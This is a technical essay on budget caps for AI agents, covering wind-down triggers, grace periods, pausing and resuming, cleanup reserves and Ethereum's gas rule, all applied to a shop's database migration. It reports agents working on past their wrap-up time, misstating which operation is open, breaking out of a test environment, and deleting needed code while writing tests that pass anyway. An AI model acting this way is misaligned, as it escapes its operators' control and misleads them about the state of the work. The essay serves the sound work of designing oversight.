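In the migration, a $9 trigger fires two turns into batch six. Finishing the batch would leave no turn for a report, so the agent deletes the partial batch, checks that the records are gone, saves the list of five complete batches and writes to the user. These four turns bring spending to $9.80.

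The shop has then paid for two turns of copying and two turns of undoing them. A harness that knows roughly what each step costs can avoid this by starting a step only if

spent so far + cost of the next step + cost of closing ≤ cap

After batch five, the agent has spent $8.60. Batch six would cost $1.40, and saving the list and writing the report would cost another $0.40, bringing the total to $10.40, which is over the limit. The harness therefore starts the wind-down before batch six begins, and the run ends at $9.00. The shop gets the same five batches for $0.80 less.

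An agent can decide when to wind down by forecasting how much of its budget the next step will use. This suits work made of similar steps, but it's less useful for fixing an unfamiliar bug, where nobody knows how much that will be. Starting the wind-down at a fixed percentage of the cap needs no forecast, so a harness could use that as a fallback.

### Termination signals and grace periods

Operating systems have long ended programs in two stages. Unix systems such as Linux do this with signals, which are short notices sent to a running program. SIGTERM is a request to end, and the program can respond by saving its data and closing its connections. SIGKILL ends the program at once, and the program can't catch or ignore it.

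When someone deletes a Kubernetes pod, Kubernetes runs a closing command if the developer has supplied one (a preStop hook), sends SIGTERM, waits for the grace period to end, and sends SIGKILL to anything still running (Raveendran, 2024). The grace period is 30 seconds by default, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*, and developers can raise it for programs that need longer. If a program exits early, Kubernetes moves on immediately. The grace period includes the time the preStop hook takes, so by default a 25-second hook leaves only five seconds for everything else.

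Cloud providers also rent out spare machines cheaply but can take them back at short notice. Programs on these "spot" machines need a similar shutdown routine.

A developer writes and tests a program's shutdown routine beforehand, but an agent usually works out its closing steps on the spot, using the same model that may have caused the problem. Thirty seconds is enough for most programs to close their files, but an agent may get only a few model replies in that time. An agent's grace period therefore has to provide enough time, turns and money.

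A program can ignore SIGTERM and keep working until SIGKILL arrives, but Kubernetes stops routing new requests to a pod that is shutting down. The harness's ban on new batches and subagents serves the same purpose.

### Final turns in current tools

Gleap, whose agents do jobs such as tagging support tickets, limits each run to $1 unless the customer changes the setting. At three-quarters of the limit, Gleap tells the agent that its budget is running out and that it should conclude or summarise. Gleap reports that agents usually comply, but gives no figures. The agent can still use all its tools after the warning, so it can keep working until Gleap stops the run at the limit.

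Bernstein restricts the agent more. In its default mode, when 20% or less of the budget is left or the agent reaches the step limit, the agent gets one final turn to commit (save) its changes and write a summary. If that turn is a single model call, the model has to write the summary before it receives the result of the commit. Bernstein also records how many agents finish this way and how much budget they have left, which could help an operator see whether the final turn comes too early.

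OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has a kit that gives the model one final turn, without tool use, when a run reaches a limit on steps, tokens or cost. According to OpenRouter's *Basic Usage*, the kit first runs any tool calls the model has already requested, then calls the model once more with an instruction to give a final answer. Developers can reword the instruction or disable the final turn. The kit still sends the tool descriptions in that turn, because removing them would change the start of the request and lose the benefit of the provider's cache.

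An agent given a final turn without tools can report but can't clean up. If the model's last request before the limit is to create a server, OpenRouter's kit creates the server and then prompts the agent for a final answer, but the agent can no longer delete the server.

The table applies each design to the migration, with a $10 limit.

| Design | When the closing turn or message comes | What the agent can do | State of the migration afterwards |
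|---|---|---|---|
| Gleap | $7.50, early in batch five | Anything, until the hard stop at $10 | Depends on whether the agent follows the request |
| Bernstein | $8, four turns into batch five | Use one turn to save work and write a summary | Four complete batches, possibly a partial fifth, and about $1.80 unspent |
| OpenRouter | $10, at the end of batch six | Write a final answer | Six complete batches, a report, the new server still running, and $10.20 spent |

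OpenRouter's design gets the most copying done, but its final turn adds spending beyond the limit. To keep total spending within $10, the shop would have to set the limit at $9.80, which the agent would reach one turn before completing batch six.

Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, limits each subagent to 30 turns and ten minutes by default, according to Gemini CLI's *Subagents*. A subagent that stops for a recoverable reason gets one recovery turn, according to code comments by Google (2025). During a grace period, it can submit its result by calling the `complete_task` tool.

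An AI bot on the forum of Discourse, a maker of discussion software, searched Google's code and reported that a subagent gets a one-minute grace period after using up its turns. It said the subagent also receives an instruction to call `complete_task` immediately with its best answer. The bot may have misread the code, and Google may have changed it since.

A report-only ending does less harm to a subagent's work than to a main agent's, because the main agent is still running. If a subagent reports the name of a server it created, the main agent can delete the server. After the main agent's last turn, a person or another program has to delete it.

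### When the final turn fails

The final turn depends on a model call, which can go wrong. OpenRouter notes that some small models return an empty reply after a successful tool call. Its kit retries once, then accepts an empty reply unless the developer has asked for an error instead. Some models also write a tool call as ordinary text in the answer unless they are told to give a final answer.

The call may also never return. ConnectOnion's *The tool finished but the turn did not* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent finished a project and handed control back to its parent agent. The files were correct, but the parent's next model call hung, so the run never reached an outcome. ConnectOnion's software had a recovery step for empty answers, but it didn't run because no answer had arrived. ConnectOnion now sets a hard limit on every model call the parent makes in the closing phase.

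OpenClaw, an agent program, limits cleanup time separately from the agent's work. When the execution budget runs out, OpenClaw interrupts the current attempt, cleans up within a fixed time limit, and then allows five seconds for queued updates. Both limits apply even to runs without a cap, since cleanup can hang in those too.

### Forced answers in two research systems

Researchers have also built systems that must produce an answer when the budget runs out. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, worked on questions that take several searches to answer. Their system explores lines of inquiry as branches of a tree, and a model scores each branch after every step. The harness picks the next branch to extend at random, giving each one the weight

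weight = V^(1/r)

where V is the branch's score and r is the fraction of the budget left. (The system has separate budgets for tool calls and tokens, and r is the smaller of the two fractions.) If two branches score 0.8 and 0.4, the harness picks the better one 67% of the time with a full budget and 94% of the time with a quarter left. The search therefore narrows gradually as the budget falls, before any forced ending.

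The forced ending, which the researchers call a backstop, applies only if the system has no answer yet when its tool calls run out or its remaining tokens fall to a set fraction of the budget. The harness then stops the search, takes the highest-scoring unfinished branch, and instructs the model to answer from the evidence gathered. The harness has to reserve some tokens for writing the answer, but it can use up every tool call because writing doesn't need any.

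The researchers also prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough budget makes the search very likely to reach an answer, but that budget can be large. If an answer takes three steps of progress and the harness always has at least a one-in-five chance of picking the right branch, their formula requires 67 steps to guarantee a 95% chance of reaching an answer. Fewer steps will often be enough, but their experiments allowed only 5, 10 or 20 tool calls, so a run could well end with no answer unless the harness forced one.

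With five tool calls, the system using GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% of questions exactly right on average across four test sets, compared with 19.4% for a majority vote over separate attempts. With ten calls, the system scored 38.8%, and 30.9% without the budget-based weighting. The researchers didn't report a test without the backstop, so its effect is unknown. The voting method counts only attempts that finished, so forced answers may explain some of the gap between the two methods at small budgets.

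In *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a controller assigns work to other model instances and stores what they produce. The controller and those instances share a budget of model calls. If the calls run out before the controller has stopped, the run must submit one of the stored answers.

This avoids writing an answer in a hurry, but the system still has to pick the right candidate. Several candidates remained at the end in roughly three-quarters of the runs the researchers examined on two of their benchmarks. The workers' confidence was sometimes a poor guide. On a set of mathematical proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranking the proofs by confidence put a correct one above an incorrect one about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with about 88% for the controller's verdicts. A harness that saves such verdicts during the run can use them to choose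 an answer at the cap without calling the model again.

Dahal and colleagues applied the same forced-submission rule to every system they compared, so their results don't isolate its effect either. The rule matters only when a run uses up its budget. On a test of rebuilding computer programs, a simpler agent running GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, so it would rarely have needed a forced ending.

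Both designs assume that an answer based on partial work is better than none. This is reasonable for a trivia question, where a guess may be right and a wrong one changes nothing outside the run. But an instruction to complete the task immediately could lead the shop's agent to switch the application over after copying only half the records. For an agent that changes things outside the run, the closing instruction should be to stop at a safe point and report honestly what remains.

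### A tool call longer than the grace period

Suppose a run has a two-hour cap and the harness keeps the last ten minutes for winding down. At minute 100, the agent asks to start an import that may take 25 minutes. The import would still be running when the cap trips, and an agent waiting for its result couldn't use any of its closing turns. The harness can prevent this by setting a latest start time for each action:

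latest start = cap − wind-down − longest expected duration

For the import, that is 120 − 10 − 25 = 85 minutes, so the harness refuses the request.

The import may also start on time but take longer than expected. The harness can then let it finish and go over the cap, or send it SIGTERM and give it time to exit cleanly. In Dahal and colleagues' system, workers that have started always finish, and some totals reached about 101% of the allowance. If the harness runs long commands in the background and returns control to the agent immediately, the agent can use its closing turns to check on the import or cancel it.

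Under a spending cap, a long import uses no model tokens while it runs, but a single tool call that starts many subagents can use up the budget before the wind-down begins. Subagents therefore need to check the wind-down trigger as well as the cap.

### An agent that carries on working

An agent may treat the closing phase as extra working time. If the harness only prompts it to wrap up, the agent can use five closing turns to copy most of another batch.

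Blocking tools by name may not prevent this, because the shop's agent can use the command line both to delete a partial batch and to start copying a new one. The harness can replace the command line with a few narrow tools for the closing phase, such as one that deletes the open batch and one that saves the list of completed batches. It should also determine which operation is open rather than leave that to the agent, which could claim that the open operation is the whole migration.

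The right list depends on how far the task has got:

| When the wind-down starts | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| During the copying | Finish or delete the open batch, save the list, delete the new server if nobody plans to continue | Start another batch, switch the application over |
| Just after the switchover | Transfer customers' recent changes, save a record of what remains | Delete either database |

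A list that doesn't change with the stage could be dangerous, because the new server holds the shop's live data after the switchover.

A strict list can also prevent necessary cleanup. If the agent opened a firewall for the import and the developer didn't think to allow closing it, the agent has to leave it open, though it can mention this in its report. Allowing the command line would let the agent close the firewall, but would also let it do anything else its permissions allow. The better choice depends on how much the developer trusts the agent and how much harm it could do in a few turns.

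### Runaway agents

Some agents should get no closing phase. If the agent that was scanning DN42 had been allowed to finish its current operation, it could have created another set of large servers. The case is clearer for an agent following an attacker's instructions. It could use its last turns to delete evidence, and even in a turn without tools, it could send the user a misleading message.

OpenAI's white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) lists interruptibility among its practices for keeping agents safe, along with automatic monitoring and limits on what an agent may do. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of the US Congress in September 2026 that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Weeks earlier, the company had disclosed that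 one of its agents had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. If an agent has broken out of its test environment, the harness should end the run without asking the agent to clean up first.

The harness therefore needs to distinguish a run that reached its cap through ordinary work from one that is out of control. Possible signs of a runaway include the same call repeated many times, attempts to use forbidden tools, and spending far above the usual rate. Gleap sets a separate step limit to catch agents that loop too cheaply to reach the cost cap soon, and labels those runs differently. Kubernetes similarly lets the person deleting a pod set the grace period for that deletion.

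These signs will sometimes be wrong. When they are unclear during the copying, a hard stop is the safer choice. Stopping a normal run leaves the shop with a partial batch that someone can delete later, while letting a hijacked agent wind down gives it several more turns with tools that can delete data. Just after the switchover, a hard stop could leave customers' addresses out of date, so the harness should also alert a person at once.

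## Pausing and resuming

In a pause, the harness saves the run's state so the agent can continue later from the same point. Unlike in a wind-down, the agent uses no turns to wrap up the work.

### What a pause has to save

Saving the conversation isn't enough to resume a run properly. The table shows what else the harness has to keep.

| Saved state | What could go wrong in the migration without it |
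|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent doesn't know which batches it has checked |
| Files | The import script and the list of completed batches are gone |
| Tool state, such as the current folder or the variables in a running program | The next command fails or runs in the wrong place |
| Pending actions, such as an unanswered approval request or a command with no result yet | The agent copies a batch twice |
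| Amount spent | The agent gets a second $10 |

Some tool state can't be saved. An open database connection usually closes during a long pause, so the harness can only save the details needed to reopen it.

The saved conversation also needs a result for every tool call, because some model providers reject it otherwise. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* explains that Think, the company's software for building chat agents, gives each interrupted call an error as its result before the next model call, so that the model doesn't silently run it again. But the call may have taken effect before the interruption. Developers can change the error's wording, and for an agent that alters data they should use it to state that the outcome is unknown.

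### A $0.10 cap on Anthropic's service

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a pause on Anthropic's agent-hosting service. The agent had to write a report on the market for observability platforms, which companies use to monitor their software. It could search the web and read pages, and its instructions told it to continue until it was confident the report was complete. Avilla set the spending cap at $0.10 so that the agent would reach it within a few minutes.

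The session paused at $0.12, above its $0.10 cap, because the service lets a model request finish if it started below the cap. The agent had worked for 13.7 seconds and run one script and ten web searches. It hadn't written any of the report or sent the user a message. Avilla describes the cap as counting only tokens, but according to Anthropic's later documentation, web searches also count, at one cent each. At that price, the ten searches alone would reach the cap.

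Avilla first tried to change the cap to $0.01, but the service rejected the change because a new cap has to be higher than the amount already spent. Avilla then raised the cap to $5. The agent resumed the interrupted turn without a new message from the user, made roughly 100 more tool calls and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

The run had therefore used less than 7% of its eventual cost when it paused. Someone deciding then whether to raise the cap would have had no draft to judge. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, the session viewer shows the agent's searches, their results and its spending. The person could have looked at those, but ten searches give little idea of what the finished report will cost.

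### The stop reason and the notification

When a session stops, the service gives a stop reason of `end_turn` if the agent finished or `budget_reached` if it hit the cap. The session's status is "idle" in both cases, so a program that checks only the status could treat an unfinished migration as complete, or delete the session to tidy up. Deleting the session also destroys its working environment and any files the agent produced there, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*.

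Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling and monitoring jobs, can run Anthropic's agents. Its *Source code for airflow.providers.anthropic.hooks.anthropic* counts an idle session as having stopped work, but has a separate `budget_reached` value, which distinguishes a paused run from a finished one.

If one agent in a session is waiting for the user's approval when another reaches the cap, the session reports the approval request instead of `budget_reached`. The user can still answer the request, but no agent makes another model call until the cap changes.

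If nobody is watching the run, the service can send a webhook, an automatic message to the customer's own server. The message identifies the session, and a supervising program can then raise the cap or leave the session paused. According to Anthropic's *Subscribe to webhooks*, the service sends this message at most once for each cap the customer sets, and the program has to look up the session's current details itself.

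The supervising program needs a spending limit too. If it adds $5 every time a session pauses, the cap only delays the spending.

### Strands and repeated invocations

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, keeps the conversation when a run reaches a limit on turns or tokens. The run stops only after any tools the model has already requested finish, so every tool call in the conversation has a result. The developer's program can then call the same agent again with a higher limit.

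However, Strands resets its usage counters to zero each time the program calls the agent. If the shop set a limit of 50 turns and its program called the agent three times, the agent could use 150 turns and spend $30. The shop would have to keep its own running total to enforce the $10 cap.

These limits in Strands don't include a time limit, but a developer can set a timer that cancels the run. Cancelling discards any reply the model is still writing and skips tool calls that haven't started. Strands distinguishes this from an interrupt, which pauses the run for a person's input and then continues from the same point.

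### Recording each completed step

A run that exists only in a computer's memory is lost if the computer restarts during the pause. Durable execution systems avoid this by saving the result of each step as it finishes. After an interruption, the program reads the saved results and continues from the first step that has no saved result. In the migration, it would find results for batches one to six and start on batch seven.

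Anthropic originally kept each session's history, harness and working files in one container, an isolated environment for running programs. If the container failed, the session was lost. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company now keeps a log of everything that happens in the session outside both the harness and the container. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

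If the container fails, the harness reports this to the model as a failed tool call, and the service can set up a new container from a standard recipe. The log still contains the conversation, but it may mention files that existed only in the old container. The shop's agent should therefore also save its list of completed batches outside the container.

Recovery can also cost money. By default, Cloudflare's software gives up after ten attempts or five minutes without progress, but sets no limit on a turn that keeps progressing. Developers can add a check that ends recovery when spending reaches a limit, but they have to track the spending themselves. The check first runs on the second attempt.

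### Restarting with a summary

A harness can instead start a fresh agent with a summary of the earlier work. This makes each model call cheaper, because the harness no longer resends the whole conversation. But the summary omits some details, and Anthropic notes that it's difficult to know which ones later turns will need.

Suppose the new database rejected 12 foreign phone numbers in batch three, so the agent stored them in a separate field. If the summary says only that six batches are complete and checked, the next agent may see the missing numbers as an error and try to copy them again. If the original agent is instead paused and resumed, it still has the explanation in its conversation. A harness that uses summaries should also keep the original conversation so the agent can look up missing details.

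### Handover notes between sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares an agent working across several sessions to engineers working in shifts who remember nothing of the previous shift. When Anthropic's engineers asked Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website from a brief description, it often tried to do too much at once. It filled its context window partway through a feature, and in the next session the agent had to guess what had happened and repair the website before continuing. Later in a project, an agent sometimes saw that several features already existed and declared the whole job done.

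The engineers responded by having the first session prepare the project for later ones. It wrote a start-up script, a progress file and a list of over 200 features, all marked as failing, and saved the starting files in Git. Each later session made limited progress and updated the notes. It also had to leave the code well documented and free of major bugs, so that the next session could start a new feature without cleaning up first. AI Engineer (2026), a write-up of a talk about this method, adds that the team stored the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one.

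Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, recommends that the progress file also record which approaches failed and why, because later sessions otherwise try them again. His agent spent several days writing software that predicts patterns in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. One note might record that a method for solving the equations was unsuitable and name its replacement. He also advises having the agent save its work to a remote copy after every meaningful unit, in case its time on a shared computer (48 hours in his example script) runs out mid-session.

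The next session has to check the notes against the current state of the project. In walkinglabs' *Coding Agent Startup Flow*, from a set of course materials, the agent first confirms that it is in the right folder. It then reads the notes and recent changes, starts the software and runs a basic test. If the test fails, the agent fixes the problem before adding anything new.

Even accurate notes can't cover anything that changes after the agent stops.

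### What changes during a pause

Suppose the migration pauses at $10 on Friday at 6 p.m., just after batch six, and the owner raises the cap on Monday at 9 a.m. By then, the new server has been running for 63 hours and has cost another $31.50. Forty customers have changed their details in the old database over the weekend. If the changes are spread evenly, about 24 of those customers are in the six batches the agent has already copied, so their records in the new database are out of date.

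Comparing record counts wouldn't reveal this, because the number of records is the same. The counts could even match if one customer had joined and another had asked the shop to delete their data. In that case, the new database would be missing the first customer and still contain the second.

The agent's access may also have changed. The password for the import may have expired. If a lock the agent had placed on the old database's structure expired, a colleague could have added a field for delivery instructions, which the agent's copying command would leave out.

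Even the saved state can expire. The environment where Google's hosted agents work expires seven days after the last interaction, according to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*. Anthropic's service keeps the conversation until the customer deletes it, but keeps files and installed programs for only 30 days after the environment is created, according to *Claude Managed Agents Sessions*, a set of notes on the service. An agent that resumes after that has its full conversation but not its earlier files.

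If the new server is on a lease, the harness has to decide whether to keep renewing it during the pause. Copying the six batches cost $8.40, so the rent exceeds the cost of copying them again after

$8.40 ÷ $0.50 per hour = 16.8 hours

If the pause is likely to last a weekend, it's cheaper to delete the server and repeat the copying later, even with the cost of setting up a new one. A backup of the new database may preserve the six batches for much less than the rent, but the agent would still have to update the records that customers had changed.

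### Checks before the agent acts

When the agent paused, its next step was to copy batch seven. That step relied on the new server being available, the password working and the first six batches being up to date. Before continuing, the agent has to recheck whatever could have changed while it was paused:

1. Compare the current time with the time of its last action. If the gap is longer than a set limit, ask the user whether to continue.
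2. Check that the application still uses the old database and that nobody else has continued or abandoned the migration.
3. Check that the server, working files, password and locks are still available, and renew any that have expired.
4. Find out what happened to any action with no recorded result.
5. Find customers who have joined, changed their details or left since the agent copied their batch, and update the new database.
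6. Compare the remaining budget with the remaining work.

Only renewing access in step 3 and updating records in step 5 change anything. Cloudflare suggests a time limit like the one in step 1 for chat agents. If the interrupted turn is more than a few minutes old, the agent can keep the partial reply without continuing it. The limit can be longer for a migration, because customers are still using the old database and the agent can find the recent changes.

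If these checks and updates take three turns, the new cap has to be at least

$10.00 spent + $0.60 for checks + $5.60 for four batches + $1.00 for the final comparison and switchover = $17.20

The report to the user costs extra. If the owner raised the cap to only $11, the agent would pause again two turns into batch seven.

A resumed agent may have no sign that these checks are needed. Its conversation ends with the result of its last command and doesn't show that a weekend has passed unless the harness adds the time. Anthropic's service rejects new messages while a session is at its cap, so the owner can't send an explanation before raising it. Raising the cap resumes the agent automatically, and it may start batch seven before it reads a message.

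The shop can put the checks in the agent's original instructions. Anthropic also lets customers change an agent's tools and permissions while a session is idle, so the owner could require approval for command-line use and then raise the cap. The agent's first command would then wait for the owner, who could refuse it and tell the agent how long the pause had lasted.

### Whether a pause can replace a wind-down

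An agent that can pause may not need to wind down. An agent can use up turns undoing recent work as it winds down, whereas a pause wastes nothing if the owner raises the cap a few minutes later. A pause also suits Avilla's research task, because the agent was only reading web pages and nobody depended on the unfinished report.

The argument for pausing is weaker if the agent runs overnight or for a customer who has stopped checking their email. If nobody answers, a pause leaves the same half-finished work and running server as a hard stop. The user also gets no explanation unless the agent wrote one before it hit the cap.

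If the owner decides not to continue, the agent has no budget left for cleanup. On Anthropic's service, the owner can't ask for a summary without first raising the cap. Raising it restarts the interrupted work, so they would then have to interrupt the agent immediately.

A pause can do as much harm as a hard stop when other people are using the system. If the agent pauses during the final comparison or just after the switchover, the shop's customers face disruption until someone responds, which could take all weekend.

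The harness can combine the two by winding down to a safe point and then pausing. After batch five, the agent saves its list and writes to the owner, and the run pauses at $9.00 instead of ending. The agent copies one batch fewer than if it had continued to $10, but the owner can decide whether to continue without first working out what state the data is in. If the owner doesn't answer within 14 hours, a separate program can delete the server, because by then the rent has reached $7.00, which is what copying the five batches again would cost.

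## Should budget be reserved for cleanup?

A reserve is a part of the budget that an agent may spend only on cleanup or on its report to the user. A wind-down needs one, because an agent can't take its closing turns if it has already spent the money for them. The argument for reserving budget for cleanup has three premises:

1. Some runs reach the cap while something they started still needs finishing, undoing or switching off.
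2. Cleanup costs budget.
3. The agent knows best what it has left behind.

If all three premises are true, the harness should reserve part of the budget before the agent can spend it. But each one holds only for some runs.

### How often agents work until the cap

Whether budget should be reserved for cleanup depends heavily on the model. *RoboARC* (2026) set agents physical puzzles to solve with a robot. Agents using OpenAI's Astra and Sol or Google's Argon used up the budget in 82% to 94% of their failed runs. Agents using Opus 5.5, DeepSeek or GLM did so in only 1% to 14%. They gave up in 54% to 86% of their failed runs, most often saying that time was running out. An agent that gives up early still has budget for cleanup, but one that works until the cap has none unless the harness reserved some.

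*ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into tasks for agents, found a similar spread. Qwen exhausted its budget on 37.3% of attempts and Haiku on none. Repeated attempts by the same model at the same task also varied. Among agents with complete results, 28% of model-task pairs included both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. A developer therefore needs many runs to estimate how often an agent will hit its cap.

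These figures count runs that reached a limit, whether or not they left anything to clean up. In *Agent in a Bottle*, 13 of the 21 runs stopped by the token cap had already delivered their file.

### Whether cleanup uses the agent's budget

Cleanup uses model budget only if the agent does it. An ordinary program can delete a server without calling the model, and a server on a lease is removed when the lease expires, even if no cleanup program runs.

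Reserving budget for the agent matters when cleanup takes judgement. If the import leaves a batch with 12 records in an unexpected format, someone has to decide whether they are errors or deliberate changes, and a program written before the run probably can't do that.

With a time cap, however, even a simple cleanup program needs a few minutes reserved if the machine that runs the harness shuts down at the deadline.

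### Whether the agent knows what it left

Unlike a list of resources, the agent's conversation shows why it created each file and server. But an agent can still remove the wrong thing even when it has all the relevant information.

*RepoClean* (2026) tested coding agents on removing obsolete code from software projects. In one task, Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. That test passed, but a previously passing test file now failed. All seven models broke something in this way, in 115 runs altogether. In 72 of those runs, the agent also repaired something else, so visible progress did not mean the cleanup was harmless.

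*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents asked to delete an irrelevant file removed the wrong one because they hadn't checked which files the program used. On file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases.

Both tests are harder than most end-of-run cleanup, because an agent usually knows more about a server it created ten minutes ago than about someone else's code. That advantage shrinks if the harness has replaced the early conversation with a summary. A log that the harness wrote at the time is more reliable than the agent's memory for listing what exists.

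### When the wind-down should start

The harness should start the wind-down when

remaining budget ≤ cost of cleanup + cost of the report + cost of the largest single step

The migration's wind-down takes three turns for cleanup and one for the report, and the largest single step takes one more. At $0.20 per turn, these five turns cost $1.00, so the trigger is $9.

The last term is there because the harness checks the budget only between turns. If it reserved just $0.80 for the cleanup and report, it would allow another turn with $0.90 remaining. That turn would leave $0.70, too little for the four closing turns. The full rule allows another turn only if more than $1.00 remains, so at least $0.80 is left afterwards.

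The estimate of the largest step has to be an upper limit, not an average. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and describes software that, like Agent libOS, reserves each call's maximum cost in advance. The software also adds a safety margin. This keeps spending within the cap only if the estimate is never below what the provider bills, the provider respects the limit on reply length, and prices don't change during the session.

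If the agent can start twenty subagents at once, the largest step is twenty calls, or $4.00. The harness then has to hold back $4.80 and start the wind-down at $5.20.

The harness should do this arithmetic itself and not ask the agent whether to stop. Lin and colleagues asked models whether a run could still succeed, and gave them the token limit and the tokens used in each turn so far. Even with those figures, the models usually recognised a failing run late.

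### Setting money aside at creation

The cost of cleanup grows as the agent works. If the agent opens a firewall for the import and creates a temporary password, undoing both might add two turns to the cleanup. The harness then has to hold back $1.40, so the wind-down starts at $8.60.

A fixed reserve can be far too small. For example, a faulty agent that creates one server per turn, with $1.00 held back, could create 45 servers before the wind-down starts. It would then have five turns left, enough to delete four servers and write a report. The other 41 would cost a total of $20.50 an hour.

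The harness can prevent this by setting aside the cost of deleting each resource before the agent creates it. It allows the creation only if

spent so far + cost of creating it + cost of all cleanup, including this resource + cost of the report + largest single step ≤ cap

Each server then uses $0.40 of the budget, half to create it and half to delete it. The agent can create 24 servers for $4.80, and the harness reserves another $4.80 to delete them and $0.40 for the report and the largest step. When the agent deletes a server during ordinary work, the harness stops reserving money for it.

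The harness has to check that the budget covers cleanup before it creates a resource. As Zhang points out, an accounting failure after an action in the outside world can't undo that action. If the harness rented the server and only then found that the agent didn't have enough budget left to delete it, the shop would still have the server.

### When a reserve pays

A reserve has a drawback even if the agent never needs it, because some runs would have used that money to finish the task. The table lists the relevant quantities, with made-up values for a company that runs many migrations like the shop's.

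| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| u | Share of runs still unfinished when the reserve begins | 0.12 |
| f | Share of all runs that would have finished by spending the reserve on the task | 0.02 |
| q | Chance that the cleanup works | 0.9 |
| D | Damage if an unfinished run leaves its mess behind | $360, a month's rent for a forgotten server |
| V | Value of a finished task | $50 |
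| h | Chance that the cleanup destroys something valuable | 0.001 |
| H | Value of what it destroys | $100,000 |

In 1,000 runs, 120 are unfinished at the point where a reserve would begin. Without a reserve, 20 of them go on to finish and 100 leave a server running. With a reserve, the agent tries to clean up after all 120 and fails in 12.

| Per 1,000 runs | Without a reserve | With a reserve |
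|---|---|---|
| Value of tasks finished with the last of the budget | $1,000 | $0 |
| Damage from leftovers | $36,000 | $4,320 |
| Expected loss from cleanup accidents | $0 | $12,000 |

The reserve pays if

(uq − f)D > fV + uhH

The left side is the damage that the reserve prevents. Cleanup works in a share uq of all runs, but a share f would have finished without the reserve and left no damage. The right side is the value of the tasks that the reserve stops from finishing, plus the expected loss from accidents. With these values, the left side is $31.68 per run and the right side is $13, so the reserve is worth keeping.

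If h is 0.003 instead of 0.001, the left side is still $31.68 but the right side rises to $37, so the reserve does more harm than good. The two sides are equal when h is about 0.0026, or one disaster in roughly 390 cleanups. Few developers could tell whether their own rate was above or below that. Even after 1,000 cleanups without a disaster, they couldn't be 95% confident that it was below.

The result also depends on the shop's other safeguards. If the server is on a one-hour lease, D falls from $360 to $0.50 and the left side falls to about four cents. The reserve then costs more than it saves, even if cleanup never destroys anything, because the unfinished tasks alone cost $1 per run. If a program deletes abandoned servers after a day, D falls to $12 and the left side to $1.06, barely enough to cover the $1 cost of unfinished tasks.

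f depends on where the cap is. The shop's migration needs $15.60 before the switchover, so no run would finish in the last dollar of a $10 budget, and f is zero. If a company sets its cap close to what a task normally costs, many runs finish just below it, and holding back a tenth of the budget would stop them from finishing. If f is larger than uq, the reserve can't be worthwhile, however high the damage.

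A run that has used most of its budget is more likely than usual to be failing, which is a reason to reserve some for cleanup. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents, now at least a year old, on two sets of software problems and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones.

The condition leaves out the value of partial work. If the shop intends to continue the migration later, the agent could have used its cleanup turns to migrate another batch. The condition also treats all unfinished runs as equally damaging, but a run that stops just after the switchover may harm the shop far more than a forgotten server would.

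### Ethereum's rule for calls between contracts

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs called contracts, has had an automatic reserve since 2016. Everything a contract does uses gas, a unit the user pays for, and a contract that runs out of gas stops. A contract can call another and give it some of its remaining gas, much as an agent gives a subagent part of its budget.

Under the rule that Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, set out, the calling contract always keeps one sixty-fourth. If N is the gas it has left after paying for the call itself, the most it can pass on is

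N − ⌊N/64⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A contract with 640,000 gas can pass on 630,000 and keeps 10,000. If it tries to pass on more, the call still goes ahead, but with 630,000.

The rule was meant to keep existing contracts working and to limit chains of calls, not to save gas for cleanup. The same proposal raised the charge for a call from 40 to 700 gas. Many contracts subtracted 40 from the gas they had and passed on the rest, so after the increase they would have requested too much and stopped working if oversized requests failed. The rule limited chains of calls to about 340, down from 1,024, because each contract in the chain has less gas than the one before. This blocked a type of attack that relied on reaching the old limit. The rule also means that a called contract can't use up all of its caller's gas.

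It is useful for agents that the system applies the rule automatically at every call, but the fraction is too small. One sixty-fourth of $10 is about $0.16, which is less than a turn costs. The harness should instead reserve enough for the parent agent's own cleanup and report. If the parent has $9.00 left and needs $0.80 for those, its subagents can share $8.20. Agents often run subagents side by side, so the harness has to subtract the $0.80 before dividing the rest. Twenty subagents would get $0.41 each, enough for two turns.

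Ethereum also reverts the changes made by a call that runs out of gas, so the calling contract needs only enough gas to handle the failure. If a subagent rents a server and then runs out of budget, nothing automatically undoes the rental. The parent's reserve therefore has to cover cleanup of everything its subagents have created, unless each subagent keeps its own reserve.

### A cleanup that deleted a production database

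The main objection to a cleanup reserve is that agents can destroy things while tidying up. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Alexey Grigorev, 2026) describes one such case in detail. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. In February 2026 he was using Anthropic's coding agent to move a new website to AWS.

Against the agent's advice, Grigorev added the website to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform, because this would save $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to create everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent used AWS's command-line tool to work out which resources were new and started deleting them.

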